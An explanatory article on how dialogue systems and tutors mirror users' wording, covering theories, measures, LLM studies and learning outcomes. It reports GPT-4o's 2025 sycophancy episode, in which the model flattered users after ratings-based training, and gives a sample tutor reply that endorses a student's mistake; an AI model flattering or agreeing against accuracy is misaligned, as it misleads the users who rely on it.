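# Dialogue systems that mirror their users' language: value for tutoring and risk of manipulation

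## What does it mean for a system to mirror a user's language?

Linguistic alignment is the tendency of conversation partners to use similar words, grammar, meanings or speech. The term is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of giving artificial intelligence good values. People align with each other and with dialogue systems, the programs behind chatbots, voice assistants and automated tutors, and these systems can also align with people. For example, if a student types "Why does the ball slow down on the way up?" to an automated physics tutor, the tutor could reply, "Gravity makes the ball slow down on the way up," or "Gravity causes deceleration of the projectile during its ascent." Both replies give the same explanation, but the first reuses the student's words and the second switches to a textbook register, where "register" means the variety of language suited to a situation or role.

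### Words, grammar, meaning and speech

The difference is easiest to see in word choice, such as *ball* versus *projectile*. Mirroring at this level is called lexical alignment, which *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025) describes as using similar terms for the same underlying concept. Repeating a user's *the* would not count, because the word doesn't name a concept.

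Grammar can align even when no content word repeats. The student and the plain reply both use a verb, *slow down*, where the textbook reply uses a noun, *deceleration*. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which people took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. People tended to describe their own, unrelated picture with whichever pattern the partner had used, "giving the book to the swimmer" or "giving the swimmer the book".

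Partners also come to picture a thing in the same way, which is called alignment of meaning. In Garrod and Anderson's 1987 maze game, players tended to describe positions as their partners had, either as a path ("two along, four up") or as a coordinate ("B4"). Both replies about the ball describe its flight as a loss of speed along a path. A tutor who answered that kinetic energy was turning into potential energy would also be right, but would have switched to a different way of picturing the flight.

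In spoken dialogue, pitch, loudness, pauses and speaking rate can also align. Speech researchers often call this entrainment. Branigan and colleagues cite a study in which people talked faster to a fast-speaking animated character and more slowly to a slow-speaking one.

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, used "alignment" to mean that two speakers hold the same mental representation. Two people who would both call a seat a sofa are aligned in this sense even if neither has mentioned it yet. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) points out that the original proposal concerned dialogue between humans. Transcripts don't show mental representations, so studies of machines count words and constructions instead.

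Those counts don't show whether the system or the user adjusted. In mirroring, the system adjusts its language towards the user's, as in the plain reply. In user convergence, the user adjusts towards the system, as when the student starts asking about "the ascent" after a few textbook replies. Both can happen in one conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured both across eight languages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The users adjusted towards the model less than the model adjusted towards them, at rates broadly similar to those between people.

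### Why people do it

Pickering and Garrod attribute alignment to priming. Hearing a word or a construction activates it in memory, and the listener is more likely to use it while it is still active. Alignment at one level also strengthens alignment at others. For example, people copy a construction more often when the verb repeats too, because hearing "giving the book to the clown" strengthens the link between *give* and that pattern. On their account, priming is automatic and effortless, and the speaker need not think about the partner at all. Working out what the partner has in mind takes more effort and serves as a back-up when priming fails. Shintel and Nusbaum (2004), in *Dialogue processing*, objected that even the most basic steps of speech perception draw on cognitive resources, which makes "automatic" a doubtful label.

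If priming alone explains mirroring, it should not matter who or what is talking, so the student should pick up *ascent* as readily from a program as from a teacher. When the program repeats *ball*, it should reactivate the word for the student and make the student more likely to keep using it, a loop that Branigan and colleagues describe as spiralling. The student's feelings about the program should not change.

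Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark proposed in 1996 that the words people choose depend on their particular partner. In their experiment, people described cards showing common objects so that a partner could reproduce the arrangement. When the set included several shoes, *shoe* was too vague, so pairs settled on terms such as *pennyloafer*. People often kept saying *pennyloafer* when later sets had only one shoe. Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners about how to think of a thing. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which listeners found a new name for a familiar object harder to understand from the partner who had established the old name than from someone with whom they had no pact.

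On this view, a tutor that accepts *ball* for several turns and then switches to *projectile* would break a pact. The student might even think the tutor now means something else. Players in the maze game reasoned similarly. Once *row* had one meaning for a pair, they introduced *line* for another. The pact account also predicts that people will reuse a machine's terms to the extent that they think it understands them. Branigan and colleagues tie this to audience design, the practice of choosing whatever the listener seems most likely to understand. A word the listener has just used is a safe choice, especially when the listener's ability is in doubt, so people should align *more* with a machine they think is limited.

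The remaining account is social. Howard Giles and colleagues developed it from the 1970s and called it accommodation, meaning the adjustment of one's speech towards or away from a partner's for social reasons. People move closer to win approval, and keep their own way of speaking or move further away to mark distance. Listeners also judge the speaker's motive. In one Canadian experiment, French-speaking listeners responded more warmly to an English speaker's switch to French when they attributed it to a wish to break down cultural barriers than when they attributed it to the pressure of the situation. Matching a partner's language can also bring tangible rewards. Branigan and colleagues cite a study in which waitresses earned larger tips when they repeated orders exactly than when they paraphrased them.

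Applied to machines, the social account predicts that users will converge with a program no more strongly than with a person, because they have no more reason to seek its approval. It also predicts that users will like a program that mirrors them, because their liking doesn't require the program to feel anything. In one study, callers rated a telephone system more favourably when it matched their speaking rate.

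To test the predictions about user convergence, Branigan and colleagues had people play a typed picture-naming game with an unseen partner. The partner was always the same scripted program, but some players believed it was a person. Each player named an object twice, always by its usual name, such as *bench*. The partner then called it something acceptable but unusual, such as *seat*, and the player had to name it once more. Players who believed the partner was a computer switched to its word 67% of the time, even though they had twice seen on screen that it understood the usual name. Players who believed it was a person switched 15% of the time. A belief that computers are limited predicts a gap in that direction, but priming and politeness do not. In a further experiment, all the players knew their partner was a computer, and only the start-up screen differed. They aligned more with a "Basic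 version" bearing a 1987 copyright date than with an "Advanced version", although the two behaved identically. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (2011) reports the same pattern.

Grammatical alignment looks more like priming. In *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices*, Cowan, Branigan and colleagues (2015) found that people aligned their grammar equally with human and computer partners. In an earlier typed experiment, people aligned equally with both when the verb changed, but more with the supposed computer when the verb repeated. The priming and belief-based accounts are compatible, and the evidence is consistent with beliefs about the partner affecting word choice more than grammar.

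The 67% figure is a poor guide to present systems, though. Wu and Cai argue that it reflects beliefs about crude machines, and that few people now think language models use language poorly. They cite evidence that users converge towards ChatGPT at nearly the rate they do towards people, and a speech experiment in which people aligned their grammar *less* with the same human partner when they believed that partner was artificial. Pacts about what to call things may be harder to form with a model than with a person. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs in a naming game. It concluded that pairs of people and pairs of models learn shared conventions, but mixed pairs do not.

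### Two measures and a baseline

Language style matching, or LSM, scores how similarly two speakers use function words, the small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), an experiment with companion chatbots, gives the usual reason for choosing them: people use these words without noticing, and the words reflect how someone is communicating more than the topic. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, apply a formula from Ireland and colleagues (2011). If one class of words makes up a share *a* of one speaker's words and a share *b* of the other's, then

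LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If 12% of a student's words are pronouns and 8% of the tutor's are, the difference is 4, the sum is 20, and the score for pronouns is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Equal shares give 1, and a word class that only one speaker uses gives 0. The score depends on the difference relative to the sum, so shares of 3% and 2% also give 0.80. Blevins and colleagues average the scores for nine classes of function words.

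A single short exchange has too little text for this measure. In the question about the ball, 2 of the 10 words are articles. The plain reply has the same proportion and scores 1.00 for articles. The textbook reply has 1 article in 9 words and scores 0.71, but adding one *the* would raise its score to 1.00.

Word overlap is the share of the reply's distinct words that also appear in the previous turn. The plain reply has nine distinct words: *gravity, makes, the, ball, slow, down, on, way, up*. All but *gravity* and *makes* come from the question, so the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. The textbook reply also has nine distinct words, but only *the* comes from the question, so the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. The measure is crude because it counts *the* as a match, counts *slows* as a new word after *slow*, and falls as a reply adds explanation. Unlike LSM, it depends on which speaker comes first. The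 share of distinct words in the student's next question that also appear in the tutor's last reply measures user convergence.

Two speakers can score high on either measure without adapting to each other. Two people who have never met will both say *ball*, *up* and *the* if they are discussing a ball in flight. Researchers therefore compare real exchanges with shuffled ones, in which they pair a turn with a reply from another conversation. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled score can count as alignment. Blevins and colleagues did this for human dialogue, replacing each reply with a random utterance from the same collection. Real replies scored higher than random ones on eight of the nine classes of function words in radio interviews, but on only one in film scripts.

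A random utterance usually differs in topic as well as in partner, so part of the excess may come from shared topic. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it, with the same shapes recurring. Its shuffled baseline matches rounds in which two different pairs describe the same shape at a similar point in the game, which keeps the topic but removes the shared history. Among people, about one turn in five contained an expression that the partners shared, but such turns were rare in the shuffled baseline. Pairs of agents running GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, shared an expression in 97.9% of turns on average, compared with 98.2% after shuffling.

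Judged on the raw score alone, the GPT-5 pairs would have looked far better aligned than the people, because their turns were about eight times as long and each agent described the shapes exhaustively in much the same vocabulary, whoever its partner was. The comparison is limited, since the agents' sessions were shorter and no person played with an agent. Its result also seems to conflict with the finding that pairs of models form conventions, though the tasks differed. For a tutor, the equivalent check is whether its replies resemble this student's wording more than that of other students with the same question.

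### Form, difficulty, content and opinion

Mirroring here concerns the form of a reply, meaning how it is phrased. A tutoring system can also adapt to a student in ways that don't involve form. It can adapt difficulty by giving a beginner the explanation in two small steps and an advanced student the equation *v = u − gt*. It can personalise content by using a free throw to explain the ball's flight to a student who plays basketball.

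These adaptations are easy to confuse because they often occur together. The plain reply about the ball is both closer to the student's wording and easier to read, so a trial comparing it with the textbook reply could not show which property had helped. If a student instead asks, "Why does the projectile decelerate during its ascent?", the textbook reply mirrors the student's wording, while the plain reply is easier to read but further from that wording.

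Sycophancy, which has its own research literature, is a model agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It copies the user's opinions, whereas mirroring copies the form of the user's language. Suppose a student writes, "The ball slows down because the push from my hand runs out, right?" A sycophantic tutor might reply, "Correct: the projectile decelerates as the applied force dissipates." This reply repeats the student's mistake, but only one of its eight distinct words comes from the student, an overlap of 0.13. Another tutor might reply, "The push from your hand ended when you let go. The ball slows down because gravity pulls on it." This reply contradicts the student, but eight of its 18 distinct words come from the student, an overlap of 0.44.

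## How do dialogue systems come to mirror their users?

A physics tutor that answers "Why does the ball slow down on the way up?" might reuse the word *ball* because a programmer wrote a rule that copies the student's nouns. The company behind the tutor might instead have told a language model to match the student's tone, or stored a record of how the student writes. The mirroring may also be unplanned, because language models learn to produce text that fits what came before.

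### Swapping in the user's words

The simplest method modifies answers a programmer has written in advance. In *Talk to Me on My Level*, Spillner and Wenig (2021) describe Konrad, a chatbot they built to answer questions about films at a fictional cinema. Konrad sorts each question into one of 21 types, such as a request for a start time. It then looks up the fact and inserts it into a template such as "[film title] starts at [time]". In the basic version, the user's wording does not affect the template.

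A second version first searched the user's message for synonyms of its own terms. If the user asked about a film's *story*, Konrad used that word instead of its default, *plot*. Programmers could not list every synonym users might choose, so Spillner and Wenig listed a few reference terms and used word vectors to recognise others. A word vector represents a word's meaning as a list of numbers (300 in Konrad's case), and words with similar meanings have similar numbers.

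A third version also copied sentence structure. It found the subject, verb and object of the question and rearranged them into a statement. It could then answer "When does Batman begin?" with "Batman begins at 8:00", where the template would have given "Batman starts at 8:00".

Spillner and Wenig preferred rules to a large language model partly because rules gave them complete control over how Konrad formed its answers. All three versions of Konrad gave the same facts, so a trial could compare them on wording alone. But Konrad had to cover only 14 films. A physics tutor would need far more templates, and some everyday synonyms would introduce mistakes. For example, a rule that replaced *velocity* with the student's word *speed* would sometimes make a correct answer wrong, because velocity includes direction.

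### Shifting a synthetic voice

A spoken system can measure the user's average pitch and adjust its voice towards it. For example, a system that normally speaks at 200 hertz (vibrations per second) and is set to move a quarter of the way towards a student's average of 160 hertz will speak at 190 hertz. Alternatively, the system could keep its own average and copy the student's changes in pitch. When the student's voice rises 10% above its usual level, the system's voice would rise from 200 to 220 hertz. The same arithmetic works for loudness and speaking rate.

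Spillner and Wenig cite two examples of mirroring. Nishimura and colleagues proposed a model that changes a system's prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness and rhythm of its speech, to imitate the user's. Hoegen and colleagues built a voice agent for casual conversation that adapted its prosody, word choice and grammar together.

### Telling a language model to match the user

A developer can ask a language model to mirror its users in one sentence, usually in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users don't normally see. In April 2025, the system prompt for GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the wording and compared two versions of the prompt that someone else had extracted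 from the model. The second version omitted the request to match the user and told the model to "engage warmly yet honestly" and avoid flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April, and the model soon became notorious for praising whatever users wrote. The company changed the prompt as a stopgap on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous model the next day. Although the timing makes the old instruction to mirror users look responsible, Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed it was not the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The episode shows that a leading company told its model to mirror users, but it is poor evidence that the instruction did harm.

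Telling a model to match the user's language may have little effect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests in Standard American English, rewrote each one in other varieties of English, and scored how much a model's replies changed with the variety. A score of 0 means that the replies did not change, and 1 means that they differed as much as the requests did. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, adding "Match the user's style and register" raised the score for British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104, but the score for African American English only from 0.001 to 0.003. When the instruction named African American English, the model used its features at more than half the rate found in authentic text, so it could produce the dialect but didn't do so when asked only to match the user. Larger commercial models may follow the general request more closely.

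Users can also give the instructions themselves. Researchers call this adaptability, as distinct from adaptivity, where the system changes without being asked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the April 2025 rollback, pointed users to custom instructions, a feature for telling ChatGPT how to behave. It also said users would be able to choose from several default personalities, because a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. A personality setting need not involve mirroring, since a student who picks a cheerful tutor will get cheerful replies even to gloomy messages.

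### Keeping a profile of the user's language

*Humans Linguistically Align to their Conversational Partners, and Language Models Should Too* (Ostrand and Berger, 2024) proposed that a model should remember how each user writes. Listeners constantly predict what a partner will say next, using what they know about that partner. When the prediction fails, as when a speaker with an American accent uses British vocabulary, understanding takes more effort. Ostrand and Berger argue that users bring the same expectations to a language model and will abandon one that is tiring to talk to, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

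Under one proposal, the model would store a profile of the user's vocabulary, grammar, formality, dialect and slang. It would prefer the user's own words to synonyms and reuse a reasonable share of the user's grammatical structures. A voice system would also match the user's speaking rate, vowels and pause lengths. The model would keep updating the profile and move gradually toward the user's style instead of copying the latest message. For example, if a user often wrote British English, the model would shift to British vocabulary and spelling.

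A running average would work for this, though Ostrand and Berger give no formula. Suppose a student's sentences have averaged 10 words and the next message is a single sentence of 30 words. If each new message counts for a tenth of the profile, the average becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 words. One unusual message makes little difference, but ten in a row would raise the average to about 23.

One of their own examples shows how a profile could go wrong. They suggest that a user who writes only common words and simple sentences, with many errors, may have a weak command of the language, so the model should write *tea* and avoid *tisane*. But people also write simply when they are in a hurry, and language learners often understand more than they can write. The profile is therefore a guess about the user's ability, and storing it would carry a wrong guess into every later session.

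Ostrand and Berger concede several risks. Collecting the data raises concerns about privacy and surveillance. Someone could use a profile to spread disinformation in the user's own voice, target advertising, or influence the user's opinions unnoticed. Too much adaptation could also make people trust or rely on a model more than they should. Ostrand and Berger limit the proposal to abstract features of language, which excludes a user's opinions and interests, but dialect and spelling errors can still reveal where someone comes from or whether they are a native speaker. However, they argue that a model that never adapts may confuse or alienate people whose way of speaking it wasn't designed for, and may even discriminate against them.

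### Mirroring that nobody designed

Language models adapt to the user within a single conversation, although Ostrand and Berger wrote that models did not adapt to individual users. They probably do so because of how they learn. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. A document usually keeps to one style, so the model predicts better if it continues in the style of the text so far. In a conversation, that text includes the user's messages. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* describes this kind of adjustment as in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from the conversation without changing its weights, the numbers set by training.

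Blevins and colleagues suggest that this is why models mirror, although their experiment measured the mirroring and did not test its cause. They used 16 open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Half were only pretrained, and half were also instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests. Each model took over one speaker's part, from the sixth turn onwards, in existing conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues written by English learners. Blevins and colleagues could therefore compare the model's reply with the original human reply to the same message, and compare both with their baseline of random utterances.

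Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 combinations. In 62.5% of them, the model matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the human reply had. In 79.2%, it reused significantly more of that turn's words. Models exceeded people less often on proper nouns (35.4% of combinations) and function words (10.4% to 56.25%, depending on the class of word). These percentages count combinations, so they don't show how far the models exceeded people.

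Some of the apparent mirroring had little to do with the partner. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers (words such as *some* and *many*) than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Only 27% of previous turns contained a quantifier, so leaving quantifiers out often counted as a match. The setting was also artificial, because the models were continuing other people's dialogues and were limited to 40 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), too few for the long answers chatbots often give.

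Instruction-tuned models generally mirrored less than pretrained ones. Blevins and colleagues think this is because instruction tuning encourages models to add new information. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated more than people did.

Instruction tuning also seems to make models less likely to mirror their users' grammar, once the amount of grammar in each reply is taken into account. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed the replies that the same 16 models gave in the learners' dialogues. The study broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and checked which of the user's rules reappeared in the reply. All eight instruction-tuned models reused more rules than the human replies did, and more than their own pretrained versions. But their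 replies contained more rules and so had more chances to match any turn, including unrelated ones, with which they also overlapped more. With the number of rules in the reply held constant, the odds that an instruction-tuned model would reuse a rule were about 40% lower than for a pretrained one, and no higher than for a person.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* also found mirroring in logs of real ChatGPT conversations, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In English, the models mirrored function words about twice as strongly as users did, and common nouns more than three times as strongly. Shared topic probably accounts for part of the noun figure. The study tried to allow for this by keeping only nouns that have a synonym, but a dictionary synonym isn't always a natural alternative. The mirroring did not increase steadily over a conversation. Only 10 of 32 tests found a significant trend from turn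 to turn, and some of those trends were downward. Developers would therefore have to build in the gradual convergence that Ostrand and Berger want.

Most of this evidence concerns adults. *Aligning to adults is easy, aligning to children is hard*, a 2024 study of dialogue systems by Dorothea French, Sidney D'Mello and Katharina von der Wense, states its conclusion in its title. If that conclusion still holds, figures from adult users will overstate how much a school tutor mirrors a child.

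If prediction is the cause, mirroring should also depend on whose words the model is predicting. Kou and colleagues gave the pretrained version of OLMo-2-7B tweets that people had written in African American English. When the model continued the text, it scored 0.080 for mirroring the dialect. When the prompt presented the same tweets as a user's messages to a helpful assistant, the score fell to 0.003. A model continuing a tweet is predicting the words of the person who wrote it, whereas a model replying to a user is predicting the words of an assistant, who would probably write Standard English. Blevins and colleagues similarly found that, on most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing more than it resembled the partner's.

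### What training on approval adds

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on sample answers and then on preferences. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred reply more likely. If people prefer replies that sound like them, this step should increase mirroring.

Preference training mostly reduced mirroring in open models. Kou and colleagues studied ten models whose developers had released versions from before and after this training. It reduced mirroring of informal style in all ten and of British spelling in nine. In OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.120 after training on sample answers, and to 0.058 after preference training. The model still gave more formal replies to formal requests, with a score of 0.141.

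On 2 October 2026, Kou and colleagues also sent 100 of the requests to five commercial chatbots, with no system prompt.

| Chatbot | Informal English | British spelling | African American English | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.053 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.037 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.385 |
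| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.502 |

The chatbots hardly mirrored informal English or African American English, but they picked up some British spelling. Scores for Nigerian Pidgin were higher and varied widely, possibly because the chatbots treated it as a separate language and replied in the language of the question. The scores are only a rough guide to what actual speakers would see, because the requests were rewritten by rule and may contain more or fewer dialect features than real messages.

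The low scores are compatible with the strong mirroring in the ChatGPT logs because the two studies measured different features. The logs study counted shared nouns and function words, while Kou and colleagues counted features such as spelling and dialect grammar and ignored phrases copied from the request. A chatbot can repeat a user's noun, such as *ball*, and still answer a question containing *y'all* in Standard English. When Kou and colleagues applied function-word measures to OLMo-2-7B's replies, the scores barely differed between varieties.

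Training can also favour some varieties of English over others even when the resulting replies look similar. Kou and colleagues compared how preference training changed the likelihood of replies that matched the user's variety and of standard replies with the same content. After they adjusted for how likely each reply had been before training, they found that all ten models had been trained to favour matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They caution that this doesn't show that a variety's prestige is the reason, because the comparison is between spelling in the first two varieties and grammar and vocabulary in the others.

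The preferences in these experiments came from existing datasets, in which fewer than 1% of the requests contained dialect features. Training on approval from a chatbot's own users could have different effects, and for opinions it apparently did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that may have combined, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the problem worse. Users in a small trial had liked the update, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not included that work in its pre-release checks. Its account covers agreement and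 flattery, but not whether ratings also teach a model to copy a user's wording.

Developers can also reward mirroring deliberately. Kou and colleagues retrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on extra pairs in which the preferred reply matched the user's dialect. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no clear effect on dialect features outside the training pairs. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model mirrored more, but it put dialect into replies to people who had written Standard English. A second set of pairs penalised heavy dialect and dialect the user had not used. This largely stopped the unwanted dialect, but the model used the trained features of African American English at only 17% of the users' rate. It also still produced some dialect when users asked for Standard English. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the same method produced almost no extra mirroring.

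## Do students learn more from a tutor that talks as they do?

Developers can make a tutor mirror its students to some extent, and researchers have studied in two ways whether similar speech helps students learn. Some measure how similarly students and tutors happen to talk, and check whether the more similar pairs have larger learning gains (improvements in test scores from before to after instruction). Others run experiments, assigning some students to a tutor that mirrors them and the rest to one that does not. The observational studies mostly concern words, while the experiments concern the voice, so the experiments don't directly test the observational findings.

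### A year of mathematics tutoring

*Linguistic Alignment Predicts Learning in Small Group Tutoring Sessions* (French, Moulder and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,641 ninth-grade students in four US school districts, and their 103 human tutors, from September 2023 to June 2024. Groups of two to five students met a tutor by video from a classroom two or three times a week. The students took a 28-question mathematics test five times during the year, and French and colleagues used the results to estimate each student's starting level and rate of improvement.

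French and colleagues measured how much people reused each other's words by counting the pairs of neighbouring words that each turn shared with the turn before. Scores run from 0, when the turns share no pairs, to 1, when they contain the same pairs. Suppose a student asks, "Why does the ball slow down on the way up?" and the tutor replies, "Gravity makes the ball slow down on the way up." Each sentence has nine pairs and they share seven, so the reply scores 7/9, or 0.78. A textbook reply about the deceleration of a projectile would share no pairs and score 0. Real tutoring scored close to 0, averaging 0.039 for tutors and 0.030 for students. These scores were still well above those the researchers obtained by shuffling the turns within each session, which keeps the topic but breaks up the exchange.

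Students improved faster when their tutors reused more of the students' words (β = 0.06), and more slowly when the students reused more of their tutors' words (β = −0.08). Here β is the difference in growth, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in reuse, after controlling for other measured factors, including starting knowledge and how much each person spoke. French and colleagues also measured similarity of grammar and of meaning, but neither predicted growth.

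These associations are weak. Growth averaged 5.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so students whose tutor reused words one standard deviation more than average showed about 0.1 points more growth. The number of turns exchanged by student and tutor had a larger coefficient (0.12). Together, the measured factors explained 1.9% of the variation in growth (a marginal R² of 0.019). Including the tutor's identity raised this to 35%.

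The two kinds of reuse also tended to occur together, with a correlation of 0.46, so the model estimated the association for each while holding the other constant. Among students who copied their tutors equally, those whose tutors copied them more improved slightly faster.

The transcripts were poor because the speech recognition software made about 57 errors for every 100 words students spoke and 33 for every 100 words tutors spoke. Random errors would mostly hide real matches and weaken the associations. But such software fills in unclear words partly from context, so it may also have created some false matches.

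French and colleagues caution that their study can't establish cause. The learning may cause the repetition, since tutors often repeat an answer because it is right, and a student who is learning quickly will give more right answers. In one excerpt, a student suggests "finding the square root", and the tutor repeats "The square root" and makes it the next step. The study also found that students who knew more at the start of the year copied their tutors less and had tutors who copied them more, which fits this explanation. The analysis adjusted for what students knew in September, but not for how well they were doing in each session.

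### When students copy a computer tutor

Earlier research had linked students' copying of a computer tutor's words to *larger* gains. Arthur Ward and Diane Litman studied 20 college students with no background in physics, who worked through five problems aloud with a tutor called ITSPOKE and took a test before and after. *Cohesion, Entrainment and Task Success in Educational Dialog* (Litman, 2012) describes how they measured user convergence. Whenever the tutor used a word, such as *acceleration*, they counted how often the student repeated it in each of the next 20 student turns. If hearing the word prompts the student to use it, repetitions should be frequent at first and then decline. Ward and Litman fitted a line to the counts and used its downward slope to measure convergence.

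Students with steeper slopes scored higher on the final test, after adjustment for their first score. The correlation was 0.6 overall and 0.8 among students who began with below-average scores, but it was not statistically significant among the rest. With only 20 students, the true overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Ward and Litman had also tried a simpler measure, the number of words that consecutive turns shared. Among students with low initial scores, its correlation with learning was 0.7 in the same group and 0.5 in a second group. However, in one of Litman's examples, the measure counts words that the tutor's reply shares with an essay the student has just written, so it mixes the student's convergence toward the tutor with the tutor's similarity to the student.

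The evidence on voice is weaker. Thomason, Nguyen and Litman (2013), in *Prosodic Entrainment and Tutoring Dialogue Success*, compared the pitch and loudness of 29 ITSPOKE students with those of the tutor's voice. Similar pitch correlated with larger gains among students with high initial scores, as did convergence in minimum loudness among students with low initial scores. No correlation was significant across all 29 students. Thomason and colleagues ran 48 tests, covering eight features of the voice, two measures of similarity and three groupings of students. They found four significant results, and chance alone would produce two or three.

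Steinhauser, Campbell and colleagues (2011), in *Talk Like an Electrician*, expected students who copied their tutor more often to learn more, but found that they learned less (a correlation of −0.49). The tutor, Beetle II, taught basic electricity through typed conversation. Forty-one students used it for about three hours, and the analysis covered the ten with the largest gains and the nine with the smallest. Beetle II often asked nearly identical questions in a row, such as why one terminal, and then the next, had a certain voltage. The researchers counted students as copying if they reused one of the tutor's earlier answers in full, changing at most the name of the component or adding or removing a negation.

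The students with small gains also copied the tutor less successfully. In one example, the tutor explained that a gap separated the battery's positive terminal from terminal 1, and the student wrongly gave the same explanation for terminal 4. The students with large gains more often reused their own earlier answers.

Part of the negative correlation probably arose because struggling students saw more answers they could copy. Beetle II gave a full answer only when a student had repeatedly failed or had phrased a correct answer poorly. Leaving out the 22 students with middling gains also tends to exaggerate a correlation.

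### Why the results conflict

The Beetle II tutor failed to interpret about 13% of answers, but students who copied its language more were not misunderstood less often. This is evidence against the idea that copying helps with a computer tutor because early systems understood only a limited range of phrasing, whereas a human tutor understands almost anything. The difference between human and computer tutors also can't explain why Beetle II and ITSPOKE gave opposite results, since both were computer tutors.

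A better explanation is that the studies measured copying differently. Ward and Litman counted single words, French and colleagues counted pairs of words, and Steinhauser and colleagues counted whole answers. A student who uses *acceleration* in a new sentence probably has some idea of what it means, but can repeat a whole sentence without understanding it. French and colleagues similarly speculate that heavy copying reflects superficial mimicry rather than the questions and explanations that help students learn. If this is right, then within the same set of conversations, students should gain more the more they reuse single technical words, and less the more they reuse whole phrases. None of the three studies made that comparison.

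Starting knowledge may also matter. ITSPOKE's students were new to physics, and the correlation was strongest among those who knew least. For a beginner, learning the tutor's terms is part of learning the subject. French and colleagues adjusted for starting knowledge, but did not report whether the association between copying and growth differed for weaker students. Picking up a tutor's words could therefore help beginners even if copying goes with slower progress on average.

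Whichever explanation is right, Ward and Litman's slopes, the voice correlations and the Beetle II results all concern students following a tutor, so they are not evidence about whether students learn more when the tutor follows them. The main observational evidence on that question is the small positive association in the mathematics study.

### Experiments with robots that mirror

In three of the experiments, the students taught the machine. Explaining a step to someone else can make people reflect on it and notice their own mistakes, so some researchers build "teachable" robots that ask for help with problems.

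*Effects of Voice-Adaptation and Social Dialogue* (Lubold, Walker and Pon-Barry, 2016) tested Quinn, a Lego robot with an iPod for a face. Forty-eight undergraduates taught it to solve algebraic equations. One version of Quinn talked only about the task, and another added social remarks, such as compliments. A third made social remarks and also shifted its average pitch to match the student's last turn. Learning did not differ significantly between the versions, but the test was too easy to reveal much. Five students had full marks before they started, and 23 of the other 43 did by the end.

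A second robot, Nico, gradually moved its pitch toward the child's. It normally spoke at about 230 hertz. With a child who spoke at 290 hertz, it would move to 240, then 250, and reach 290 after eight exchanges. At each new problem, it returned briefly to its normal pitch and started again. It never moved more than 75 hertz from its normal pitch.

Lubold, Walker and colleagues had 72 children, with an average age of 11, spend 30 minutes teaching the robot Nico to solve ratio problems (*Automated Pitch Convergence Improves Learning in a Social, Teachable Robot*). They again compared a task-only robot, a social robot and a social robot that mirrored the child's pitch. Average test scores rose from 20% to 27% with the task-only robot, from 20% to 33% with the social robot, and from 24% to 42% with the social robot that mirrored pitch (Lubold, 2018, *Producing Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment in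 a Robotic Learning Companion to Build Learner Rapport*).

Students gained significantly more with the mirroring robot than with the task-only robot (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would appear in about 5 of every 1,000 such experiments if the robots were equally effective). Those two robots differed in social talk as well as pitch, although the study's title presents the result as an effect of pitch. The two social robots differed only in pitch, and the gap between their groups was not significant (p = 0.6). Boys gained more with pitch mirroring than with social talk alone, while girls gained slightly less. That difference between boys and girls was significant in only one of Lubold's three analyses of learning.

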